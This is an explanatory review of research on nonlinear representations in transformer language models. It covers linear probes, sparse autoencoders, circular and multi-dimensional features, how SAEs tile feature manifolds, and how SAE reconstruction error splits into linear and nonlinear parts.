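# Searching for nonlinear representations inside transformer language models: methods and what has been found

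## What it means for a language model to represent something linearly or nonlinearly

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Interpretability researchers study what information about the text the network computes at each stage, and in what form it represents that information. Most of their tools assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and that the concept is present to the extent that the network's internal state points in that direction. These tools could miss a concept represented in another form, or split it into several pieces. Researchers have proposed several methods for finding such concepts, and have reported a number of candidates, which they call nonlinear representations. The term covers at least three different things, two of which many researchers would call linear.

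### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers (768 of them in the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the token's vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is called an activation.

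The teaching slides *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026) show how an MLP processes the name "Michael Jordan". A first matrix compares the activation with stored patterns, including one for "Michael", one for "Jordan" and one for both. A nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, then switches each pattern on or off. A second matrix adds a fixed vector to the residual stream for every pattern that is on. In this example, the sum of these vectors represents "plays basketball", a fact that neither word contained and that later layers can now use.

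A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in this way and that later layers can use. A target variable is a property that a researcher looks for, and it may not be a feature, because the model may perform its task without representing it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made the term "linear representation hypothesis" common. In their account every feature i has its own direction aᵢ, and an activation x is the sum

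x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i on that input. For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", an example from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, the features for tennis, for England and for a decisive victory would have positive strengths, and nearly all others would be at zero.

This formula combines two claims, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) separate in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The first is that features are one-dimensional, each lying along a line. The second is that an activation is a sparse sum of features. Sparsity matters because any d linearly independent directions can be combined to give any d-dimensional activation, so a sum is informative only if it has few terms. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) therefore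 treats sparsity as a separate hypothesis.

The number of features, M, is supposed to be far larger than the number of dimensions, d. Elhage and colleagues showed how this can work by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. The network can tolerate or filter out this interference as long as few features are active together. This packing is called superposition, and it scales well because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d.

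A model can store features linearly without making them linearly readable. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives an example in which the feature "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). Measuring along the cat direction fails because a happy text without cats also scores 1. Measuring along (1, −1) works because it gives 1 for cat and 0 for happy. So the direction used to read a feature can differ from the direction used to write it. With many features, good reading directions may not exist at all. If at most k of m features are active at once, some nonlinear method can recover them all from a number of dimensions of order k·log(m/k). Linear recovery needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k). A model with too few dimensions for linear recovery could therefore still satisfy the formula above.

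### Reading an activation, and changing it

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier or regression model trained to predict a target variable from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, while a nonlinear probe has a hidden layer between the activation and the output.

Probes need labels, so they find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Engels and colleagues write its training objective as the minimum, over two matrices E and D, of

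‖x − D·ReLU(Ex)‖² + λ‖ReLU(Ex)‖₀,

summed over many activations x. E turns the activation into a code, whose units are the latents. Each column of D is the direction that one latent adds back. The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second counts the latents in use, with λ setting the price of each. (Training needs a smoother penalty in place of the count, which has no useful gradient.) As *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) points out, this design takes both linear representation and superposition for granted: the output is always a sum of directions, and there are more latents than dimensions. An SAE will return directions whether or not the model stores its features that way.

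Both tools decode information from activations, but neither establishes that the model uses it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain that the literature often conflates whether information can be decoded with whether the model uses it. Testing for use requires an intervention. In an interchange intervention, a researcher replaces part of one input's activation with the same part of another input's activation. For example, a researcher can copy the part that supposedly holds the weekday from the prompt "Two days after Thursday is" into the prompt "Two days after Monday is". If the answer changes from Wednesday to Saturday, later layers use the weekday information in that part. If the answer doesn't change, the probe may have found information that the model never uses.

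### Three things that go by the name of nonlinear

One example of a multi-dimensional feature is a model's belief about which of three languages a text is in, stored as three probabilities such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). These always sum to 1, so over many texts the points fill a flat triangle, and specifying a point in it takes two numbers. The triangle can't be split into two independent features, because for any two perpendicular axes drawn in it, the range of one coordinate depends on the value of the other. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible, roughly, if no rotation or shift turns it into two statistically independent features, or into features that never occur together. The triangle is irreducible by this definition, whereas latitude and longitude are reducible if they vary independently, and "breed of dog" is reducible if each breed has its own direction. Although the triangle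 is irreducible, it is flat, and a linear probe can read all three probabilities without error.

A representation can also lie on a curved manifold. Suppose a model stores a compass bearing θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ). North is then (1, 0), east (0, 1), south (−1, 0) and west (0, −1), with all other bearings on the circle through these points. The bearing has one degree of freedom, but the circle spans two dimensions. A linear probe for the angle in degrees that is exactly right for north, east and south (0, 90 and 180) must return 90 for west, where the correct answer is 270. A linear probe for cos θ, however, is perfect. Elhage and colleagues noted that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, and here the answer differs between the angle and its cosine. An interchange intervention works under either description, because swapping the components in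 the plane swaps the bearing and changes nothing else. The circles that Engels and colleagues found for weekdays are of this kind, and they are also multi-dimensional features.

The third case is harder on the tools. An appendix to *Toy Models of Superposition* packs two variables x and y, each between 0 and 1, into the single number

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z,

where Z is a whole number and the brackets round down. With Z = 10, the values x = 0.7 and y = 0.4 give t = 0.74, so x occupies the first decimal place and y the rest. If x and y are independent and uniform, a linear probe for y explains 1% of its variance, although t determines y exactly. Now try to transplant y alone from an input with t = 0.29. The correct result would be 0.79. But t has only one dimension to swap, and swapping it gives 0.29, which changes x too. No linear subspace isolates y, and such a variable has a strictly nonlinear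 representation in the sense that matters most for this subject. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, report a real instance, in small recurrent networks that mark a token's position by magnitude.

### A quarrel about the word

The first version of the paper by Engels and colleagues, from May 2024, was titled "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear". Two months later Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah conceded that the 2022 definition had combined two separate claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and argued that the second is deeper. Features are linear in the mathematical sense if they combine by addition and a feature grows stronger by scaling.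 A circular feature can meet both conditions. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin; moving outward along the ray strengthens the value represented there, and moving around the circle changes the value. On this view, a circular feature is something like a continuous family of ordinary directions, and most interpretability work could continue with little change, though Olah wrote that it would be "back to the drawing board" if mathematical linearity failed.

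The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 has "One-Dimensionally Linear" in its title. According to a footnote, the two-part statement of the hypothesis came out of the discussion of the earlier manuscript. The footnote also describes the circles as linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and the title as denying only that this subspace is one-dimensional.

Later papers still use "linear" in different ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the same circles as "non-linear". *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) states the hypothesis in terms of subspaces of any dimension, so the circles confirm it. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) complicates both positions by showing that ordered circles, like the one for the months, can emerge when a network compresses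 and reconstructs one-dimensional features. It also describes features that encode a value, such as a coordinate, along a single line. Doubling a coordinate gives a different place, not a stronger presence of the same place, so the feature is one-dimensional without being mathematically linear. Either of Olah's two claims can therefore hold without the other.

The dispute is partly about wording, but it also matters in practice. Linear tools can detect a flat or curved feature inside a small subspace, even if they describe it badly, but they may miss a variable like y above entirely.

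### Why linear storage is likely but not guaranteed

The main reason to expect linear storage is that every layer begins by multiplying activations by matrices. Attention does so three times, to compute queries, keys and values, and the MLP does so once. If a feature is stored along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in a single step. Elhage and colleagues add that a layer that matches patterns naturally represents features as directions, since a better match gives a larger number.

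They also gave reasons to doubt that models use codes like t much. The model would have to unpack the code before computing with it, gradient descent would have to learn near-discontinuous packing and unpacking functions that fit together, and the extra neurons would outweigh the space saved. By their count, the scheme in their example needs about 36 neurons for packing and unpacking before it beats a linear one. They said that their extrapolation to large models was intuition, and listed the use of nonlinear representations among their open questions.

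This doesn't guarantee that features are stored linearly, because the operations after the first matrix are nonlinear. For example, two neurons can compute the absolute value of v as ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), so a model could store "extreme" as a large value of v in either direction. The next MLP could read this feature directly, but a linear probe would find nothing if both signs were equally common. Attention compares tokens by multiplying one linear reading with another. For two bearings α and β on the circle above, that product can equal cos(α − β), which is 1 when they agree and −1 when they are opposite, so the model can compare angles without storing either one along a line.

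Lee and colleagues observe that the theoretical results deriving linear structure from the training objective apply only to the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Nobody has a good explanation for this. They also cite Merullo and others (2025), who found in two models that relations whose terms often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, had a linear form, while relations whose terms occur together less often, such as company and chief executive, did not.

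### Some features, or all of them?

Lee and colleagues credit Smith (2024) with distinguishing a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, on which some features are directions, from a strong form, on which all are. The weak form has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because it allows for features that are not directions. A single strictly nonlinear feature is enough to refute the strong form. Lee and colleagues prefer to drop both forms and make each claim about one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of inputs. That seems right, though it means that the many papers that cite the hypothesis to justify a linear method can no longer rely on it as a general justification.

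Smith accepts the weak form but argues against what Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis, which combines the strong form with the assumption that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. One objection is that a growing catalogue of latents is no sign of a deeper understanding of the model. For example, if a model stores three colours and three shapes as six directions, a large enough SAE may learn nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape. In the limit, it could assign a latent to every data point.

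Peng and colleagues partly answer this objection with a theorem. They prove that if activations are exact sparse sums of a rich enough set of features, no dictionary can describe them with fewer active directions per input, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many. This favours the true features over invented compounds. But the theorem requires every combination of features to occur, with freely varying strengths, so it doesn't cover Smith's example, where no shape is both red and blue. Their experiments are more persuasive. In two text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into single vectors, about 70% of the features in SAEs with some 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 latents. This is good evidence that many directions are stable, and so for a robust version of the weak form. It can't support the strong form, because a variable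 that no latent captures wouldn't affect the percentage.

Smith also makes a broader objection, that some of what a model knows is not stored as a variable in any code, linear or nonlinear. For example, a chess program may choose a move because a deep search scored it highest. The program's memory holds the choice, but the reason for it may exist only as the behaviour of the whole search. Smith, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, calls such knowledge tacit and argues that some of it is unavoidable, because if applying a rule always required an inner statement of the rule, applying that statement would require another, and so on without end. A defender of the strong form can answer that the missing directions exist but have no human name, and it is unclear what experiment would decide between the two views. If Smith is right, a search for nonlinear representations would miss tacit knowledge,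 just as a linear probe does.

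## How linear probes and sparse autoencoders miss or split nonlinear features

Suppose a model stores a yes/no variable as distance from the origin in some plane of its activation space. Activations for "no" inputs lie on a circle of radius 1, and activations for "yes" inputs lie on a circle of radius 2. The two answers are equally common, and the angle is uniformly distributed on both circles, so the angle carries no information about the answer.

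A linear probe for this variable draws a straight line through the plane and labels every point on one side "yes". The most accurate line just touches the inner circle. All the "no" points then fall on the correct side, but only a third of the "yes" points lie beyond the line, so the probe is right on 2/3 of inputs, compared with 1/2 for guessing. A probe trained with logistic regression, the usual method, would do worse. Because both circles are centred at the origin, it would give both coordinates a weight of zero and do no better than guessing.

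The probe can score 100% if its input is the squared length, x² + y². This equals 1 for every "no" and 4 for every "yes", so any threshold in between separates them. A nonlinear probe can do just as well from the raw coordinates. With four hidden neurons, two for each absolute value, it can compute |x| + |y|, which is at most 1.42 on the inner circle and at least 2 on the outer one. The model's next MLP could compute the same sum.

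SAEs share part of this weakness. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out the region of activation space in which each latent is on. In an SAE with ReLU latents, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, as it is for a linear probe. A latent that stays off for the whole inner circle can therefore cover at most a third of the outer one. A TopK SAE instead scores all latents and keeps the k highest. Without bias terms, doubling an activation doubles every score, so it keeps the same latents on both circles. In tests ranging from toy data to real activations, Hindupur and colleagues found that SAEs failed to isolate concepts whose arrangement didn't suit the encoder.

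The SAE can still retain the variable, even though no single latent represents it. Four latents pointing along the positive and negative x and y axes reconstruct both circles exactly, and their activations sum to at most 1.42 for "no" and at least 2 for "yes". But each latent is active on half of the "yes" inputs and half of the "no" inputs, so anyone inspecting it alone would conclude that it has nothing to do with the question.

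### What it would take to capture a manifold

The same gap between what a code contains and what its latents stand for appears with curved features, where researchers have measured it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, start from a generalised version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of points on manifolds:

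x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), over the few manifolds i present in the input.

Here mᵢ is a point on manifold i, such as a particular weekday, and fᵢ maps that point into activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the usual sum of directions. Bhalla and colleagues use this model because they can reason about it, and they do not claim that it describes how networks work.

Each manifold fits inside a flat subspace of some dimension k, which is 2 for a circle and 3 for a helix. An SAE captures a manifold to precision ε if there is a fixed set S of at most k latents such that, for every point x on the manifold,

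‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the latents i in S,

where zᵢ(x) is the strength of latent i and Dᵢ is its decoder direction. So the same few latents must do the work everywhere on the manifold, with only their strengths changing.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE captures a manifold if three conditions hold. The dictionary must contain k directions that together span the manifold's subspace. The SAE must reconstruct the manifold with an error of at most λ. The largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary, μ, must be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle (k = 2) and 1/5 for a helix (k = 3). The precision ε is then of the same order as λ.

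This result is limited because it assumes that training has already put the right directions in the dictionary. A single pair of near-duplicate latents anywhere in the dictionary breaks the condition on μ. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure that picks directions one at a time and refits their strengths after each pick. That procedure allows negative strengths, which most SAEs don't. Two latents with non-negative strengths reach only the wedge between their directions, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three latents. But among any three directions in a plane, some pair has an absolute cosine of 1/2 or more, above the limit of 1/3. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the simplest case, a circle centred on the origin, in an ordinary SAE, though this problem might not arise for a circle far enough to one side of the origin.

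### A weekday circle in pieces

If the seven weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart, with Monday due east, an SAE could rebuild them with the four axis latents from the two-circle example. Monday needs only the east latent, at strength 1, while Tuesday needs east at 0.62 and north at 0.78. The SAE would capture the circle in every respect except the exact number of latents, because one small group describes all seven days and the strengths trace out the circle.

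Another SAE could have seven latents, each pointing at one day, so Tuesday needs only one latent at strength 1. Both codes reconstruct the days exactly, but the seven-latent code is sparser by either of the usual measures. For Tuesday, it uses one latent instead of two, and a total strength of 1 instead of about 1.4. The training objective penalizes active latents but not inactive ones, so it favors splitting the circle among many latents that each cover a small part of it.

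With one latent per weekday, the activation strengths no longer show the order of the week. Going from Tuesday to Wednesday switches one latent off and another on, and so does going from Tuesday to Saturday. The order appears only in the decoder directions, where adjacent days have a cosine of 0.62 and days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. A researcher reading the latents one by one would find seven weekday detectors and no sign that the days form a circle.

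Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, the latents divide the manifold among themselves and are almost never active together, like the seven weekday latents. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold, with heavy overlap. For example, thirty weekday latents might include some for Monday mornings, some for both Monday and Tuesday, and some for the weekend. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the worst case for interpretation because the latents neither form one small group nor represent clearly separate parts of the manifold.

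Two other groups have studied why training leads to tiling. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a feature that fills part of a d-dimensional subspace, with vectors of length t. If an SAE may use at most k latents at a time, with k smaller than d, then rebuilding the feature to within ε takes at least

C·(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

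directions, where C doesn't depend on ε. For a circle and one latent at a time, this means that halving the error doubles the number of latents. With evenly spaced non-negative latents, staying within 10% of the radius takes 32 of them, and staying within 5% takes 63.

This bound no longer applies once the SAE can use as many latents as the subspace has dimensions. But Dalili and Mahdavi prove that under a penalty on total strength (the ℓ₁ penalty), adding more directions lowers the loss even when the existing ones already span the subspace. This is because, as in the weekday example, a latent that points straight at a data point rebuilds it with less total strength than two latents at an angle to it. They don't extend this result to TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. In Mistral-7B, an open language model, they selected 77 SAE latents that responded to the names of months. The 12 that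 contributed most to the representation of the months supplied only 28% of the set's total activation.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, tested the incentive to tile a manifold with latents by training SAEs only on points on a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, and levelled off only after dozens. When they also varied the points' distance from the origin, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. This exception may matter because Olah's account of a circular feature implies the same variation, since moving outward strengthens the value.

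### Tests on known manifolds and on Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues first tested whether SAEs capture manifolds using synthetic data, where the true manifolds were known. They built 48 manifolds, six variants each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. They rescaled the manifolds to the same average size so that large ones wouldn't dominate training. Each data point was the sum of points from a few manifolds, four in the evaluation data, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these points, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active, depending on the SAE.

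The capture score measures how much of a manifold the SAE still rebuilds when all latents are switched off except the n whose decoder directions best explain that manifold. A score near 1 with n equal to the manifold's dimension k means the SAE has captured it compactly. The score was highest when the SAE could use about four latents at a time. With fewer, the score fell, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and each manifold was split into fragments. The score also fell with more, as redundant latents switched on at every point and diluted the code.

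The benchmark shows that the number of latents allowed to be active can determine whether an SAE captures a manifold or tiles it. It is weaker evidence of how well SAEs handle crowding, because the shapes' dimensions suggest that all 48 manifolds together need about 126 of the 128 available dimensions and could fit with little or no overlap. The location of the peak is also a little odd, since four manifolds of these types together occupy about ten dimensions on average, more than four latents can span.

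To test a real model, Bhalla and colleagues took activations from layer 19 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. They wrote or collected sets of texts that each varied one concept. One set had 420 sentences naming a time and a day, and others gave temperatures in Fahrenheit, ages, years, geographical coordinates, or colours as hexadecimal codes. The activations for each set formed a recognisable shape, such as a circle for days and a helix for years. Steering along several of these shapes changed the model's answers smoothly, which suggests that later layers use them.

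Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of general text: the standard type with an ℓ₁ penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and they analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in activations. The SAEs rebuilt the manifolds, but not compactly. As more latents were allowed per manifold, the reconstruction score kept rising, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

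Individual latents each responded to one region. On the weekday circle, different latents dominated around different days, and the borders between them depended on the type of SAE. On the years helix, most SAEs had some latents that activated once every ten years, following the year's last digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

Some of the excess may come from latents that respond to other differences between the prompts. The weekday sentences also varied the time of day, and the colour prompts contained different strings of characters. Latents that respond to these differences would add to the count without tiling anything. This seems unlikely to explain the whole result, since the region-by-region responses show tiling directly, but it makes the size of the excess hard to interpret.

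Perhaps the clearest evidence that SAEs preserve the geometry of a manifold comes from comparing different SAEs. Bhalla and colleagues found that their latents agreed poorly on random text but strongly when the comparison was restricted to points on a single manifold. The SAEs had cut up the same shape in different ways. This could partly explain why SAE latents change from one training run to the next. It also means that a list of latents is a poor guide to the shapes in a model, even if the SAE has preserved them all. Bhalla and colleagues propose using an Ising model, a method from physics, to group latents by which ones tend to switch on together or exclude each other.

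### Stored along a direction, but not readable along one

A linear probe can also fail on a feature that has its own direction, because a feature stored linearly can't always be read linearly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three features stored in a plane, at most two of which are active at once.

To put numbers on such a case, let the three directions be 120 degrees apart, with feature 1 along the x-axis and strengths between 0 and 1. A researcher wants to know whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. If it has strength 0.6 and feature 2 has strength 1, the x-coordinate is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. If feature 1 has strength 0.4 and nothing else is active, the x-coordinate is 0.4. The weaker case gives the higher reading. Tilting or shifting the line doesn't help, because the point for 0.4 lies inside a triangle whose corners all belong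 on the other side. Yet the activation determines the strength of feature 1 exactly. It is

z₁ = ReLU(x + |y|/√3),

which a probe with a hidden layer can compute.

When many features are active, their interference adds up. The contributions of k active features to a single reading can all point the same way, so each overlap must be smaller than about 1/k, which leads to the factor k² in the requirement for linear recovery. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that a million concepts with 100 active at once need about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical model with 4,096 dimensions falls between the two. Garg and colleagues show that the higher requirement also applies to yes/no features, and that adding a bias and an activation function to the probe doesn't change it much.

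These figures leave out unknown constants, so they are only a rough guide. They also describe the worst combination of features, while on most inputs positive and negative interference partly cancel. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that overlap between two directions does no harm if the features are never active together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports that overlap can even help. In small networks trained to compress lists of the words in a text, related words had overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". Features that often occur together can therefore remain linearly readable despite overlapping.

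Linear probes do well on the kinds of labels researchers usually test. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared methods on eight text-classification tasks, such as sentiment in product reviews and topic in news stories, using activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B. Linear probes averaged 95.6% accuracy, and a probe on codes from a nonlinear sparse-coding method averaged 95.8%.

The gap was larger on synthetic data with up to 500 concepts, where some combinations of concepts appeared only in the test set. The linear probe scored 83% and sparse coding 92%. A probe can learn to rely on a concept that always accompanied the target in training, and then fail when one appears without the other. No public benchmark of natural text withholds known combinations of concepts from training, so it isn't clear how often probes on real language models fail this way.

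### The encoder's shortcut

Although an SAE is nonlinear, it can still fail to recover features that a linear probe can't read, because its encoder computes each latent in a single pass, as a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates followed by a simple nonlinearity. For example, the |y| in the formula for z₁ above gives the strength one slope in y above the x-axis and the opposite slope below it, but a ReLU latent has only one slope where it is active.

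Iterative sparse coding starts with a code of all zeros for an activation, then adjusts the feature strengths step by step until no small change improves the balance between reconstruction error and sparsity. A standard SAE encoder computes its code in one pass, and the amortisation gap is how far that code falls short of the best sparse code for the same activation. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that this gap can't be zero when two or more features can be active at once and there are more features than dimensions, even where exact recovery is possible in principle. On activations from GPT-2, they found that encoders with hidden layers could produce more interpretable latents.

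The theorem covers every sparse combination of features, but Costa and Tolooshams note that the gap can be small on data that resemble the training set. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a stronger reason not to blame the encoder for everything. They found that the encoder does fall short, but that errors in the learned directions do more damage. On synthetic data with up to 10,000 concepts, iterative coding with the true directions reached about 97% accuracy on unseen combinations. Keeping the directions an SAE had learned and replacing only its encoder with iterative coding barely helped, because many of those directions were wrong. An older method that learns the directions by iterative coding did better with few concepts, but it also failed with 5,000.

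A better encoder wouldn't stop an SAE from splitting manifolds. The four latents that reconstruct a circle have activations ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), which a one-pass encoder already computes exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi also assume optimal codes in their result about extra directions. Tiling lowers the loss even with perfect encoding, so preventing it requires a different objective or a different kind of latent.

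### Which failures are misses

An SAE misses a variable in the strict sense only if the variable is in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the reconstruction were perfect, a nonlinear probe could recover from it any variable it could recover from the original activation. When a variable survives reconstruction, the SAE has only fragmented it. To tell which has happened, one can train the same nonlinear probe on the activations and on the reconstructions, and check whether accuracy is lower on the reconstructions.

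By this standard, an SAE fragments the weekday circle. It also fragments the two-circle variable if it reconstructs the radius well, although a linear probe on the activations misses that variable entirely. A linear probe also misses a feature lost to interference, and an SAE recovers such a feature only if it learned that feature's direction during training.

An SAE can more easily lose information from the code t in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which packs two variables into one number, because the second variable, y, accounts for only 1% of t's variance. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance in activations, about as much as those in the Llama test, could drop y completely with almost no effect on its loss. Good reconstruction therefore helps preserve variables that change the activation a lot, but does little to preserve fine-grained ones.

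Fragmentation can also make an SAE miss features, because it has a limited number of latents and those that tile a common manifold aren't available for rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model this with two power laws. The frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold falls as n^−β when n latents tile it. If β is smaller than α, extra latents accumulate on the common manifolds. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. It's still unclear whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the true frequencies of features in language models, or whether their manifolds are more like the thin circle that the SAEs tiled or the thick ring that they didn't.

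## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Any nonlinear feature that an SAE misses altogether must be in the SAE's error, which is the activation minus its reconstruction. This error is large enough to contain a lot. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

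### The error floor

An SAE's error falls as it gets wider, meaning as it gets more latents. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and found that the error followed

L(n, k) = A(k)·n^(−α(k)) + B(k),

where n is the number of latents, k is the number that may be active at once, and L is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. The first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but B(k) stays the same. For k = 32, their fitted constants give roughly 1.49·n^(−0.163) + 0.20. At 16 million latents the first term is about 0.10, so two thirds of the remaining error belongs to the floor.

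Gao and colleagues hadn't expected the error to have a floor. They suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise, which is very hard to compress with an SAE. In their experiments, doubling the number of latents reduced the error by about 16% on GPT-2's activations, but by less than 3% on random Gaussian data of the same dimension. A component of the error that shrinks so slowly would look like a floor at any width that is practical to train.

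The floor is also an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could rebuild every activation with a single active latent, because it could have a latent for every possible direction. So B(k) stands for whatever would take an impractical number of latents to rebuild, which may include nonlinear features.

### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much of the error a linear map can predict from the activation itself. Their method has three steps:

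1. For each activation x, compute the error e(x) = x − SAE(x).
2. Find the matrix W that minimises ‖Wx − e(x)‖² over many activations. (The map also has a constant term, omitted here.)
3. Call Wx the linear error, and call the rest, e(x) − Wx, the nonlinear error.

The nonlinear share of the unexplained variance is then

FVU_nonlinear = 1 − R²(x, SAE(x) + Wx),

which is the fraction of the variance in x that remains unexplained after adding the linear prediction to the reconstruction.

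If a feature has its own direction a, of length 1 and at right angles to all other features, and the SAE has no latent for it, the resulting error is (a·x)a, the component of x along a. This is a linear function of x, so W can reproduce it exactly. Features that the SAE hasn't learned should therefore show up as linear error, which should shrink as wider SAEs learn them.

Engels and colleagues applied the method to 329 publicly available SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped roughly the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. They fit the linear maps on 150,000 of the remaining 247,000 or so activations and tested them on the rest.

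The error was surprisingly predictable. Linear probes explained 70 to 95% of the variance in its squared length, with the weakest results in the first and last few layers. Linear maps explained 15 to 72% of the error vector itself, and less for SAEs that were wider or had more active latents. The percentages for the error vector are averages over coordinates, so they aren't quite shares of the total error, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but this alone doesn't explain why the error was predictable. If it did, the predicted error would point the same way as the activation, with a cosine near 1 rather than the observed value of about 0.5.

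In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs got wider, so nearly all the improvement came from a fall in the linear error. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active, Engels and colleagues fitted the total unexplained share of variance as 0.186 + 2.708·n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. The fit gives 31% at 16,000 latents and 22% at a million. In an SAE with 16,000 latents, the two kinds of error were about equal, which puts the nonlinear error at roughly 15% of the variance. If the nonlinear error stays at that level, it makes up about two thirds of the total error at a million latents. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though there were too few SAEs to be sure.

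### Is the nonlinear part different?

Engels and colleagues compared the two parts in three ways, first by training a new SAE on each part of the error from one SAE. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error. The latents of the nonlinear-error SAE were also about five percentage points less interpretable, measured by how well another language model could use a short description of a latent to predict when it would be active. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. The SAE still explained 41% of the variance in the supposedly nonlinear error as a sparse sum of directions.

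The second comparison used the length of each part. If features are at right angles and each is either off or on at a fixed strength, the squared length of their sum is the sum of the active features' squared strengths, which a linear probe can compute exactly. A linear probe can't compute the squared length of the two-circle variable. Engels and colleagues found that the length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict than that of the linear error. This could be a sign of nonlinear structure, but features that overlap or vary in strength would also make the length harder to predict. The squared length of the whole activation was almost perfectly predictable, which they call reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. It's only mildly reassuring, because the test could miss a nonlinear feature that has little effect on the length.

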